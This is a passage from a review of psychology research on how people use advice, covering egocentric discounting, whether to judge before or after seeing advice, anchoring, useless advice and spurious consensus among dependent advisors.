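In early experiments with numerical answers, judges moved only a small part of the way towards the advice. According to Yaniv, judges in Harvey and Fischer's (1997) cue-learning task moved 20% to 30% of the way. In one of Yaniv and Kleinberger's (2000) experiments, on historical dates, judges gave the advice an average weight of 0.29. Their judges noticed the difference between good and poor advice, but discounted both. In Yaniv's later experiment, 28 of the 30 students gave the advice, on average, less than half the weight.

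Psychologists call this *egocentric discounting*, which means giving one's own opinion more weight than its accuracy warrants. The term fits Yaniv's experiment because the advice was slightly more accurate than the judges' first answers. By the formula in the previous section, a weight of 0.27 would be best for a judge whose advisor's typical error was about 1.6 times the judge's own.

Later studies found much the same. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 articles from 2006 to 2020 and report that people estimating quantities move about a third of the way towards the advice on average.

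Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 129 separate groups of participants, 17,296 people in all, and found an average weight on advice of 0.39. This is a little higher than the usual estimate of about a third, probably in part because they included questions with no right answer. When judges had no particular information about the advisor's quality, they moved 35% of the way towards the advice on factual questions and 55% on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts.

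Matters of opinion have no true answer to measure accuracy against, so it is hard to call a low weight on advice a mistake or a high weight a success. The 35% figure is more useful for understanding how people use advice on questions of fact.

The strongest predictor of how far judges moved toward the advice was what they had heard about the advisor. They moved 32% of the way when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Because 48% is close to equal weighting, Bailey and colleagues think it suggests that discounting may be less common than researchers have thought. They add that a judge should arguably go beyond 50% when the advisor is better than the judge. The best weight for the better advisor in the previous section's table was 80%, so a judge who gives that advisor 48% is further from the best weight than one who gives an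 equal peer 37%.

Bailey and colleagues also say that people treat poor and neutral advisors alike because they fear bad advice more than they hope for good advice. But in their own analysis they found a small, statistically significant difference in how people treated the two, so there may be no equal treatment to explain.

There are other reasons to treat the 0.39 average with caution. The spread of results suggested that some studies with low weights had gone unpublished. Adjusting for this lowered the figure for apparently good advisors from 0.48 to 0.41 and lowered the other two figures by less. Setting negative weights to zero also raises the average. Average weights differed widely between groups, from 0.16 in one study of life expectancy to 0.71 in one about buying a car. Almost none of this variation came from chance differences between samples, so the overall average is a poor forecast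 for any particular task.

The meta-analysis cannot show whether judges gave advice the weight it deserved. Bailey and colleagues could determine the advice's accuracy for only 35% of the results, and they left accuracy out of their main model for this reason. So they need better evidence for their claim that perceived quality predicts the use of advice and actual quality doesn't.

Kämmer and colleagues list many things that change how much advice people use without changing how good the advice is. People who feel powerful are more confident and take less advice, while people who haven't slept are less confident and take more. Anxious and grateful people take more advice, and angry people take less. People also give more weight to advice they have paid for.

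People discount advice less when they choose between options. In one study in the review, people predicting whether a share price would go up or down relied on advisors more than the advisors' records warranted. Kämmer and colleagues say researchers still need to find out why. One possibility is that a choice forces people who are unsure to follow the advice completely or not at all. Many of these tasks also involve repeated decisions, so people can learn which advisors to trust.

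### How much accuracy they gain

Yaniv found that one other student's opinion reduced error by 20%. In a second experiment with 48 students, error again fell by about 20%, from 50.1 years to 40.2. Kämmer and colleagues also give 20% as the typical gain from one piece of advice.

Most of the gain in the second experiment went to people who knew less. Yaniv split the students into two halves by the accuracy of their first answers. Error fell by 27% in the less accurate half and by only 6% in the more accurate half. The true gap is probably smaller, because Yaniv used the same answers to sort the students and to measure how much they improved. A student who made several lucky guesses would count as knowledgeable and have little room to improve.

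Further opinions add less, as in the calorie simulation. Yaniv and Milyavsky gave students other students' answers to questions about historical dates. Error fell by 27% with two opinions, 28% with four and 33% with eight. With two opinions, 51 of the 55 students became more accurate.

The students would have been more accurate at every group size if they had taken the median, the middle number when all the opinions are in order, instead of revising their answers themselves. Their final answers were only about as good as the midpoint between the highest and lowest opinions, the worst rule that Yaniv and Milyavsky tried. One reason is that students kept their first answer 38% to 40% of the time, even when they saw eight other opinions, although fewer than 5% of all first answers were exactly right.

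Advice can also make people less accurate. Kämmer and colleagues found that people in experiments rarely ignore advice completely, so sufficiently bad advice harms their estimates. The 20% gain therefore applies to advice from people who are about as good as the judge. Advice from a worse source may reduce the judge's accuracy even if the judge gives it little weight.

### Advice close to and far from the first estimate

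People seem to give less weight to advice the more it differs from their own view. In Yaniv's second experiment, the computer picked advice that was on average 24, 50 or 94 years from the student's first answer. The more knowledgeable students gave it weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17. The less knowledgeable students gave it weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, with no clear decline.

Yaniv used only three distances between the advice and the first estimate, so could not see what happens when the two are very close. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, used fifteen, from 5% to 75% above or below the first estimate. In the first of their six experiments, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals. They were told the advice came from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier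 study, but a computer generated it from each student's own answer.

Students gave little weight to the advice closest to their own estimate. The weight rose steeply and then fell slowly as the advice got further away. When the advice was 5% away, students left their estimate unchanged about 80% of the time. A second experiment, with calories instead of distances, produced the same pattern. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people treat a small difference as no difference. Someone who guesses 1,000 kilometres may see little point in changing the answer if an advisor says 1,050.

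Near advice can have an effect even when people give it little weight. The students became more confident in their own estimates when the advice was close to those estimates, and this effect disappeared once the advice was about 35% to 40% away. The extra confidence had no basis, because the advisor's numbers came from the students' own guesses. With a real advisor, agreement between independent estimates would be some evidence that both are about right.

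People can also move further when the weight falls. Suppose a judge at 100 moves to 110 after advice of 140, and to 115 after advice of 200. The weight falls from 0.25 to 0.15, but the judge has moved further. The students showed this pattern, moving further the further away the advice was, up to the largest distance in the experiment. A researcher who reports only weights could easily give the impression that extreme advice has little influence.

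It can be sensible to discount an opinion that is far from the rest. Yaniv and Milyavsky found that dropping the most extreme opinions and averaging the others worked well with five or nine opinions in total. But the students' behaviour was a better fit for a rule of dropping the opinions furthest from their own.

The six guesses about the orange from the calorie experiment were 100, 90, 84, 320, 140 and 50. The student who guessed 100 would drop 320 and 50 under either rule and get an average of about 104. The student who guessed 320 would drop 50 and 84 under the self-centred rule and get an average of about 163. The self-centred rule does little harm to people whose first guess is typical, but it keeps people with an unusual first guess from finding out that it is unusual.

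### Pairs as judges

Organisations often have two or more people take advice and then make a decision together. Minson and Mueller (2012) found that pairs gave advice less weight than individuals did and were more confident in their first estimates, although those estimates were no more accurate. Minson and Mueller concluded that working together makes people too closed to outside opinions.

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt objected in 2013 that a pair's estimate already contains two people's opinions. If all three people are equally good judges, a pair should give the advice a third of the weight, while an individual should give it half. Pairs should therefore give it two-thirds of the weight that individuals do, which is about what they had done. Minson and Mueller replied that this argument holds only if the two members bring independent opinions. Their pairs had discussed each question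 straight away, and one member's first suggestion may have pulled the other towards it.

The 2019 experiments, with 303 pairs and 194 individuals, tested both views. In the first experiment, individuals gave advice an average weight of 0.36 and pairs gave it 0.23, about two-thirds as much. In the other two, individuals gave it 0.29 and 0.31, and pairs gave it 0.18 and 0.22.

In the first experiment, pairs and individuals were both off by about 16 percentage points on Minson and Mueller's original questions, such as the percentage of households with pets. On some new questions, where people were as likely to guess too high as too low, the typical error was 32% for pairs and 56% for individuals. Pairs gave advice less weight than individuals did on both sets of questions, which was reasonable only on the new ones, where pairs were more accurate.

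Schultze and colleagues conclude that pairs act on a general belief that two heads are better than one, and can't tell when it is false. The second experiment supports this less clearly, because pairs who went straight into discussion were more accurate than individuals on the original questions. People also didn't apply the belief to their advisors. In the first experiment, they gave advice from a pair no more weight than advice from one person. Pairs seem to consider how many people made an estimate only when the estimate is their own, which is a form of egocentric discounting.

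### Why people discount advice

Yaniv argues that people favour their own opinions over an advisor's because they weigh opinions by the evidence they can think of, and they know the reasons only for their own. A student who dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 may remember something about the British Empire that points to that date, but has no such evidence for the advisor's answer of 1830.

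This explains why students who knew less gave advice more weight (0.33) than those who knew more (0.20), since they had fewer reasons to weigh against it. It also fits Kämmer and colleagues' finding that people take more advice when it comes with a good justification.

A second explanation is that people think they are better than their advisors. Yaniv doubts this because people who overrated themselves would not adjust to how much they knew or how good the advice was. But people can overrate themselves and still adjust. Using average errors in place of standard deviations, the formula for the best weight gives about 0.47 for the more knowledgeable students and 0.64 for the others. Both groups gave the advice roughly 0.3 less weight than that. The less knowledgeable students rightly gave it more weight than the others did, but both groups gave it too little, as one would expect if everyone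 slightly overrated their own ability.

The results for pairs also give this explanation some support, because pairs were more confident than individuals even when they were no more accurate. However, confidence explained only a small part of the difference in the weight they gave to advice in the first experiment, and Schultze and colleagues could not detect any contribution from it in the second.

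The third explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to whatever number one starts from. Unlike the other two, it accounts well for people moving towards advice they know to be bad, because the advice is itself a number that can pull a judge's answer. But the judge's first estimate is also an anchor, so anchoring does not clearly predict discounting unless we also assume that one's own number is the stronger of the two. Anchoring also has trouble with the students who left their estimates unchanged when the advice was very close, since a small pull should still produce a small movement.

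To separate these explanations, Trouche and colleagues (2018) secretly swapped the labels on some questions, so that participants saw their own first answer labelled as advice and another number labelled as their own. Participants favoured the number they believed was theirs. If they had favoured the answer they had reasons for, they would have moved towards the "advice". Kämmer and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence against Yaniv's account.

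The swap is also a problem for the simplest form of anchoring, in which people stay close to the number they first thought of. But people may still make up new reasons for whatever they take to be their own answer, or trust a number more because they think it is theirs.

Belief in one's own superiority holds up best under this test, but it is not a sufficient explanation by itself. Zonca and colleagues' participants kept discounting advice even though they got feedback after every trial. People may also keep their answers for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Kämmer and colleagues mention the fear of looking incompetent and the prospect of regretting a change that turns out badly. Yaniv's students had little reason to fear looking incompetent, since they answered privately on a computer and didn't have to justify anything, but they still discounted advice.

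The explanations suggest different remedies. If people lack the advisor's reasons, the advisor should supply them. If people overrate themselves, they need feedback on their accuracy, although Zonca and colleagues' results suggest that feedback won't be enough. If people are too attached to their first answer, it may help to show them the advice before they have one.

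## Showing human advice before or after the judge forms a view

Sniezek and Buckley's judges were more accurate when they chose an answer before seeing advice, although showing advice first may sound like a good remedy for egocentric discounting. The results of later experiments seem mixed. Rader and colleagues found that people do better if they judge before seeing advice, while Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that they do better if they can't form a view of their own at all.

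The order would make no difference to a judge who used information perfectly. Someone who looks at a photograph and then hears another person's guess at the subject's age has the same information as someone who hears the guess first. If the two tend to give different answers, the order has changed how they use that information.

### Judging first and the push-away effect

Rader and colleagues compared the two orders in five studies, mainly by asking people to guess the age of someone in a photograph. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, one of the studies had 605 online participants, who could earn a small bonus by guessing within three years of the right age. Half saw the advice before the photograph. The others saw the photograph, made a guess, then saw the advice and could revise their guess. The researchers told everyone that the advice was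 another participant's answer, but it was actually the median guess of a separate group, which is usually more accurate than one person's guess.

People who saw the advice first gave fewer answers close to it than people who judged first. They seemed to start from the advice and then move a little above or below it. Rader and colleagues call this the *push-away effect* and found it in all five studies.

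A researcher who looks only at averages can easily miss this effect. Suppose the advice is 40, and half the people who see it first settle on 37 and half on 43. Their average is still 40, as if they had followed the advice. To see the effect, the researcher has to compare how many of their answers fall near 40 with how many do among people who formed a view independently.

People who saw the advice first had less confidence in it, and in the second study this lower confidence statistically accounted for the push-away effect. In the third study, they were also more likely to judge the advice unfavourably and to look for further evidence. A plausible explanation is that a first guess gives people something to check the advice against. Someone who has already guessed 38 will probably take advice of 40 as confirmation. Without a guess of their own, they would check 40 against the photograph,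 where some detail, such as a few grey hairs or a smooth forehead, nearly always suggests it is wrong.

The fourth study, with 1,232 people, tested accuracy. Some participants got bad advice, taken from the highest or lowest guesses in another group, so the advice for a man of 40 might be 20 or 60. People who saw such advice first stayed too close to it, even when it was highly improbable. People who guessed first were misled much less, because they tended to ignore advice that was far from their own guess.

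Anchoring can lead people both to move away from good advice and to stay too close to bad advice. If the correct answer is 40 years, someone who starts at 20 and adjusts modestly will stop well short, and someone who starts at 40 and does the same will end up a few years off. In their fifth study, Rader and colleagues found that people also moved away from the starting number in classic anchoring tasks when that number was the median answer.

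Judging first was therefore more accurate whether the advice was good or bad. Both orders were better than no advice, a comparison that Sniezek and Buckley's results do not settle. Someone who can only show advice early should still show it, provided most of it is reasonable. A judge who hears "20" and then estimates that a 40-year-old man is 30 would presumably have done better without advice.

The label on the advice may have made the push-away effect more harmful than usual. Participants thought they were seeing one stranger's guess, so moving a few years away from it was not unreasonable. Doing so hurt their accuracy because the number was really a median. A small push away from a single peer's advice, which would often be several years off anyway, should do less damage.

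### Judging without knowing the question

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's first experiment compared the 34 students described earlier, who knew which food they were judging, with 33 others who saw only a letter in place of its name. The second group had to rely on six guesses by people who had known the food.

The students who did not know the food were more accurate, with final answers off by 66.0 calories on average, compared with 76.2 for those who knew it. Every student had six opinions to work with, since those who knew the food had their own guess and five others. Averaging the six would have been about equally accurate in both groups, so the difference came from how the students combined them.

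The students who knew the food mostly stuck to their own guesses. They left their first answer unchanged 52.5% of the time, while the students who didn't know the food answered with the first number on their list only 12.3% of the time. On average, the final answers of students who knew the food were 27 calories from their own first guess and about 100 from each of the other five numbers. The other group's final answers were between 84 and 91 calories from each of the six numbers, so they treated the numbers much more evenly.

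The second experiment, with 89 students, tested whether writing down a first guess caused the problem. This time nobody wrote one. Both groups saw six other people's guesses, but only one group also saw the name of the food. The results were nearly the same as in the first experiment. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form a private estimate as soon as they know the question, and then favour the opinions closest to it.

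In the third experiment, 46 students first estimated the calories in an unnamed food from five other people's guesses. The computer then showed them the food's name and let them change their answer. Another 46 students saw the name and the five guesses together. The table gives the average errors in calories for all three experiments and the students' confidence that their answer was within 15% of the true value.

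| Experiment | Error, food named | Error, food hidden | Error of the simple average | Confidence, food named | Confidence, food hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first guess written down) | 76.2 | 66.0 | 55.2 and 54.9 | 56% | 47% |
| 2 (no first guess written down) | 76.0 | 66.1 | 53.6 and 54.8 | 56% | 48% |
| 3 (food revealed later) | 78.2 | 63.9, then 66.2 once revealed | 58.3 and 56.6 | 58% | 44%, then 60% once revealed |

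The students in the third experiment changed about 80% of their answers after they learned what the food was, and their second answers differed from their first by 56 calories on average. Knowing the food gave them a strong opinion and raised their confidence by 16 percentage points, but it did not significantly change their accuracy.

In all three experiments, the more accurate group was less confident. The students who didn't know the food presumably felt at a disadvantage. If students were asked which version of the task they preferred, they would probably choose the one that made them less accurate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel point to a similar result from 2007, when Hall, Ariss and Todorov asked students to predict basketball games from the teams' statistics. Students who also learned the teams' names were more confident and less accurate.

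The simple average was more accurate than both groups in every experiment, by 7 to 22 calories. This limits the practical value of hiding the question, because an organisation with six opinions on a case would do better to average them than to show them to someone who doesn't know what the case is. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that their procedure is mainly a research tool. The closest practical example they describe is a panel of doctors who drew up guidelines on gallbladder surgery. The panel's administrator could not express an opinion and combined the doctors' views with an averaging formula.

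### Why the two sets of results differ

Both papers are about people who see advice before they have settled on an answer, but they make different comparisons. Rader and colleagues' participants all saw the photograph and differed only in whether they saw the advice before or after forming a view. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's first two experiments compared people who knew the question with people who didn't. Those two experiments therefore show that a judge's own view can do harm, but not that advice should come first.

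The closest thing to a test of order is a comparison between two experiments. Students in the first experiment, who wrote down a guess before seeing other people's, were off by 76.2 calories, compared with 76.0 for students in the second, who saw the food and the other guesses together. Writing down a first guess seems to have made no difference, although these were different students and those in the second experiment saw one more outside opinion.

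The third experiment did delay the students' own view, and this helped. After learning what the food was, they were off by 66.2 calories, 10 fewer than the students in the first experiment, who judged first and also saw five other guesses. Rader and colleagues' advice-first participants also saw advice before the thing they were judging, yet they did worse than people who judged first.

The most likely reason for the difference is the number of advisors. With one advisor, the judge's own view is half of the available information, and it is worth having even if the judge overweights it. With five advisors, it is only a sixth, and overweighting it wastes much of what the advisors know. People don't adjust for this. In the experiments in *Context of advice*, judges gave several opinions together about as much weight as they would have given one.

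The table compares the accuracy of a judge who always gives their own estimate 70% of the weight with that of someone who has no view and averages the advice. The judge and advisors are equally good, and their errors are independent, with a typical size of 10.

| Number of advisors | Judge gives own view 70% | Average of the advice, no view of one's own | Best use of all the opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
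| 1 | 7.6 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

With one advisor, a judge with no view can only copy the advice, so the judge who overrates their own opinion does much better. With two advisors, they do about equally well, and with five, it is far better to have no view. The real advantage of having no view is smaller, partly because people's errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the error with five advisors is 8.7 for the judge with a view and 7.7 for the judge without one. Real people without a view also don't average advice perfectly, as the students who couldn't see the food showed. Having no view therefore probably becomes better at somewhat more than two advisors.

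Extreme advice is also easier to spot when there are several advisors. In a list of 120, 90, 84, 320, 140 and 50, anyone can see that 320 is out of line, even without knowing which food the estimates are for. If 320 is the only number on the screen, judges have only their own knowledge to tell them it is wrong. A judge who has already estimated 100 will be suspicious, while a judge who starts from 320 may adjust to 250 and think that cautious. Rader and colleagues tested the situation in which a first guess is most useful, because they gave people a single piece of advice that was sometimes absurd.

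Writing down an estimate may also matter. In the third calorie experiment, the students had written down an estimate based on the advice before they learned what the food was, whereas Rader and colleagues' advice-first participants had only seen a number. Perhaps people come to see an estimate they built from others' guesses as their own, and so protect it to some extent, as they usually do their own opinions. Neither paper tested this, and none of these experiments varied both the number of advisors and the order. An experiment that gave people either one opinion or six, before or after they judged for themselves, would show whether the number of advisors explains the difference.

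### Forecasters who forecast first

Harvey and Harries (2004) studied judges who had to combine forecasts from several better-informed advisors. Judges who had already made their own forecasts of the same outcomes were worse at combining the advisors' forecasts. They seemed to include their own forecasts without meaning to, even though these were worse than the advisors'.

In a second experiment, people combining forecasts gave extra weight to those labelled as their own, even when the label was false. This matches Trouche and colleagues' experiments, in which people favoured whichever number they believed was their own. People also gave extra weight to their own forecasts when these weren't labelled as theirs, which suggests that belief is not the only explanation. They may have recognised the numbers, or the reasons that had led them to a forecast may have made it look plausible again.

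Harvey and Harries advise people who combine forecasts from better-informed advisors to consider making no forecast of their own. The advice fits their case, since a poor forecast adds little to several good ones. It would be bad advice for a judge who knows something the advisors don't. It also depends on people being able to avoid forming a view, and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's second experiment casts doubt on that. A manager who knows the company and sees the sales forecasts will have some idea of next year's sales whether or not anyone asks for it.

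### First choices based on part of the evidence

A first view is most harmful when people form it from misleading evidence. Researchers study this with *hidden profiles*, group tasks in which each member's information points to the wrong option and the group can identify the best one only by combining what its members know.

In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people information about job candidates and then a record of a group discussion that contained all the facts. Most people whose initial information was misleading still failed to find the best candidate. They rated facts that fitted their first preference as better than facts that didn't, which accounted for their mistakes.

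In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) ran a clearer test of the effect of choosing first. Students had to pick the best of three candidates for a professorship from three one-page lists of facts. The researchers made candidate B look best on each list by including the same six good points about B every time but only three of A's nine, with a different three on each list. Anyone who combined the lists could see that A was the best choice.

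Sixteen students read one list, chose a candidate, then received the other two lists and chose again. Eighteen others received all three lists at once and chose once. In the end, 25% of the first group chose candidate A, compared with 78% of the second. The groups were small, but the difference is very large, and both groups had the same facts when they made their final choice.

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested whether people stick to a first choice only when others seem to support it. Students first received information that favoured either candidate B or candidate C. They then read a record of a discussion in which two other people confirmed the facts in favour of B. In both groups, 58% kept their first choice, although the discussion gave C no such support.

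Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people examine facts that contradict their view more closely than facts that agree with it. Closer examination turns up more weaknesses, so the contradicting facts look worse even if people aren't trying to defend their choice. This may be related to Rader and colleagues' results. People who judge first seem to scrutinise the advice that disagrees with them, while people who see advice first seem to scrutinise all of it, including advice they would have agreed with.

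Sniezek and Buckley's judges also had to choose between options, but they benefited from choosing first, probably because their first choice drew on their own knowledge. A judge answering a question on business knowledge may know things that the two advisors don't, so the first answer adds information. A student who has read one of three lists knows nothing that the three lists together don't contain, so choosing early adds no information and only gives the student a preference to defend.

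The lists contained facts, not recommendations, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if an advisor had told the students to choose A. It is closer to a manager reading one report before the others arrive, or a doctor settling on a diagnosis before the test results come back. If more evidence is certain to arrive, it is better to wait for it.

### Advice that people do not expect

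Participants in a judge-first experiment usually know that advice is coming. Outside the laboratory, people often think they have finished a judgement by the time someone offers an opinion. If people take less advice when they don't expect it, experiments would make judging first look better than it is. The same is true if people try less hard on a first guess they expect to revise, a risk that Yaniv guarded against.

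Researchers ran five experiments on whether expecting advice changes how much weight people give it. In the first two, with 200 and 292 participants, people estimated the carbon footprint of products. Some knew from the start that they would see advice and could revise their estimates, while others found out only after making all their first estimates. The two groups did not differ significantly in the overall weight they gave the advice.

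In the next two experiments, the instructions before each question said that advice was either 80% or 20% likely. People then gave slightly more weight to advice they had expected than to advice they hadn't, by 4.6 percentage points in one experiment and 2.3 in the other. The fifth experiment, with 1,111 people, used the same probabilities but went back to collecting all the first estimates before showing any advice, and the difference disappeared.

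Expecting advice did not detectably change how much people's accuracy improved in any of the experiments, and it had no consistent effect on their first estimates. First estimates clearly differed in only one experiment, where they were more extreme and more scattered among people who did not expect advice. This is the opposite of what would happen if expecting advice made people lazy. The experiments therefore give little support to the worry that people put less effort into their first estimates when they know help is coming, at least in online guessing tasks with small rewards. A difference of 2 to 5 points in the weight given to advice is also small, since people typically give it a weight of about a third.

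These experiments couldn't separate the effect of expecting advice from the effect of expecting a chance to revise, because people who expected one also expected the other. The surprise was also mild, since participants had only typed a number into a web page before the advice arrived. Someone who has announced a decision to colleagues, or has already acted on it, has stronger reasons to resist late advice.

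### How judging first can spoil the advice

Outside the laboratory, a person who has already formed a view often reveals it when asking for advice, which cannot happen in the standard experiment. In an example from OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of the journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, someone who wants to know how long a project will take could ask just that, or could add, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?"

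The second version gives the advisor an anchor. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people include an anchor in 20% to 50% of their requests for numerical advice, in laboratory tasks and in more natural settings. The researchers then ran five studies with 6,981 participants to find out why people do this and how it harms them.

People included anchors more often when they wanted to make a good impression on the advisor, for example by showing that they had already thought about the problem. Advisors did think better of them, but the final decisions were less accurate, because an advisor who has heard the judge's view tends to repeat some of its errors.

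Suppose the project will take 12 weeks. The judge guesses 8, and the advisor would say 16 if asked an open question. Their average is exactly right. If the advisor hears "8 weeks" first and moves 30% of the way towards it, the advice will be 13.6 and the average will be 10.8. The advisor's answer is now closer to the truth, which makes the harm hard to notice. But the average is worse because the judge's guess now counts twice, once on its own and again as part of the advice.

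The loss is typically moderate. A judge who gives an equally good peer's advice 30% of the weight cuts their error from 10 to 7.6. If the peer has first moved 30% of the way towards the judge's view, the error falls only to 8.2, so the judge loses about a quarter of the benefit.

The judge may also become too confident. The advice is now 5.6 weeks from the judge's guess instead of 8, so the two seem to agree more than they do. Close advice raises confidence, as in the experiment on European capitals, but here the advice is closer partly because the advisor saw the judge's guess. This can happen even when advisors aren't trying to please the judge, since they may treat the judge's number as information. That would be sensible if the judge were not about to combine the same number with the advice again.

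Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, ran two studies with 2,109 participants and found that people who had engaged more deeply with a decision before seeking advice were more likely to reveal their view to the advisor. By their findings, the usual recommendation to think first makes this problem worse. They suggest that thinking hard about a question brings a person's own view to mind more easily, so it slips into the request.

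This weakens the case for judging first only when the advisor answers after hearing from the judge, not when the advice already exists, as with a written report, a second reader's recorded opinion or a database of earlier estimates. With a live advisor, the judge can avoid most of the harm by not revealing the first estimate. Reif and colleagues found that people who were trying not to influence their advisors included fewer anchors in their requests, so a reminder to ask an open question may be enough. But a judge who does this gives up the chance to look well prepared, which a junior employee asking a manager for advice may be unwilling to do.

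### When each order works better

Judging first is better when the judge knows something about the question and will see one person's answer. The first estimate preserves what the judge knows and makes the judge less likely to move away from good advice. It also protects against badly wrong advice, which matters most when nobody has checked the advisor's record. Judging first takes more time, since the judge has to work out an answer that the advice may make unnecessary. The judge will probably still give the advice too little weight, though this does little harm when the advisor is an equally good peer.

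Judging first has a greater downside when the advisor is much better than the judge, because it protects an opinion that deserves little weight. Harvey and Harries' results suggest that the judge will have trouble setting that opinion aside. For example, a patient with no medical training gains little by settling on a diagnosis before seeing the doctor.

A judge who will see several independent opinions has more reason to read them before forming a view. In the third calorie experiment, judges wrote down an estimate based on the opinions alone, then looked at the case and revised it. The evidence comes from students guessing calories. Averaging the opinions would have been even more accurate, so the procedure makes most sense when a person has to make the decision.

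This procedure would be a mistake for a judge who is much better than the advisors. If five advisors have independent errors of typical size 10 and the judge's errors are half as large, the judge's typical error falls to 3.7 when they give their own view 70% of the weight and the advisors' average 30%. Using the advisors' average alone gives a typical error of 4.5. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel make the same exception for judges with superior expertise, but they add that it is hard to establish who has it in a group of doctors or economists with similar training. Research on discounting shows that people who believe they are the exception are often wrong.

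When evidence arrives in stages, the judge should wait for all of it before choosing, especially if the early part may be unrepresentative. This applies even to a judge with only one advisor, because the first choice would rest on facts the judge will see anyway.

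## Checking confidence, wrong advice and later unaided judgement

A cue can lower the average error and still do harm that the average doesn't show. It can pull judges towards meaningless numbers, make them overconfident, or leave them worse at answering on their own. A tester who only compares answers before and after the cue will miss most of these effects.

### Worthless advice

Judges in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis moved 32% of the way towards advice even when its description suggested that it was poor. This may not be a mistake, because a poor advisor may still know something. To test whether people can ignore advice completely, researchers have to give them advice that contains no information and tell them so.

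In four experiments reported in *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017), judges systematically moved their estimates towards advice they had been told was useless. In an earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"), the advice consisted of random numbers that a computer had supposedly generated. Judges were told that the numbers had no validity, but they still did not discount them fully.

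Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt attribute this to anchoring. The shift remained after they accounted for how much judges intended to use the advice, and the pull did not depend on how good the advice was. If they are right, some of the weight people give to good advice is also unintended, and the weight-of-advice measure overstates how much people trust the advisor.

Giving a number even a little weight can cause a substantial error if the number is far off. Suppose a judge correctly estimates that two cities are 1,000 kilometres apart and then sees the random number 5,000. Giving that number a weight of only 5% moves the estimate to 1,200 kilometres.

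Real advisors give poor advice more often than random advice, and judges have trouble working out how poor it is. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, had students estimate the weight of objects such as a hammer and an umbrella without touching them. One group saw estimates by the least accurate of 61 people who had done the task before, and the researchers told them that this advisor had come last. The advisor's estimates were off by 523% on average, but the students thought they were off by 134%. The students' own estimates were off by 235% before they saw the advice and by 248% afterwards, an increase that could be due to chance.

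In another of their experiments, on distances between capitals, students who knew that their advisor had come last of 76 estimated the advisor's average error at 58%, when it was 146%. A judge who sees only a rank, or a label such as "unreliable", knows to be careful but not how careful. Knowing the size of the advisor's past errors would probably help more.

A tester can measure the pull by replacing the cue with a random number on some questions and telling judges that it is random. It is best if judges draw the number themselves, for example by rolling dice, because they may suspect that a number shown to them was chosen for a reason. Half of the numbers should lie above the judge's first estimate and half below. Judges who think again may move towards a more sensible answer anyway, and if all the numbers lie on that side, the tester will mistake this movement for the pull of the numbers.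 The tester also needs to keep negative weights, because setting them to 0 would make even judges who revise at random appear to be pulled.

When software makes a shaky recommendation, a warning beside it is a weak safeguard, and not showing the recommendation is safer. Rader and colleagues found that asking judges for their own answer first helps against absurd advice. Bad advice can still influence them, though, as the judges who moved towards useless advice had already made their own estimates.

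### Advisors who share errors

Bad advice is harder to resist when several advisors give it. Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?* that advisors whose errors depend on each other usually give less accurate advice than independent ones but agree with each other more. A judge who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy will therefore prefer the less accurate group.

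Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, showed this with the calorie task. Participants made their own estimate first, then saw three other people's. On half of the questions, the three came at random from a pool of 100 earlier estimates. On the other half, they were among those in the pool closest to the participant's first estimate. A line at the top of the screen showed which kind of question it was.

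Participants were more accurate after seeing the random estimates than after seeing the ones chosen for closeness, but their confidence rose only after the close ones. They could also bet on their final answers. According to *Echo Chamber Confidence*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the experiment, they bet on 58% of the answers they gave after seeing the close estimates and 42% of those they gave after seeing the random ones.

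Participants could learn almost nothing from the close estimates. Agreement is evidence that someone is right only if it would be less likely when they are wrong. Here the estimates were selected for being close to the participant's own, so agreement was likely whether the participant was right or wrong. In a pool of 100 guesses about an orange, a person who says 90 and a person who says 140 can each find three people who roughly agree. Only someone with a very unusual guess, such as 900, would learn something, because even the nearest guesses would be far from theirs.

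Participants knew, at least in principle, how the opinions had been sampled on each trial, as Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky stress in a 2008 conference abstract with the same title. Telling judges that their advisors are not independent is therefore not enough to protect them.

The chosen estimates were closer than the random ones both to each other and to the participant's own answer. Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, separated these two differences by adding a third condition, in which the advisors agreed with each other but were far from the participant's first estimate. As in the original experiment, how much accuracy improved depended on whether the advisors were independent, but confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to the participant's own answer.

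Three advisors who all make the same mistake are less likely to create false confidence if the judge starts out disagreeing with them. A tester should therefore worry most about cases where the judge shares the advisors' mistake, for example because they trained in the same place or read the same report. People who choose their own advisors may create such cases by asking those who think as they do.

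Agreement among sources can mislead people when the sources are not independent. In four experiments, Yousif and colleagues (2019) found that people were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports of it came from a single primary source as when the sources were independent. This happened even immediately after participants had said that an independent consensus was more believable.

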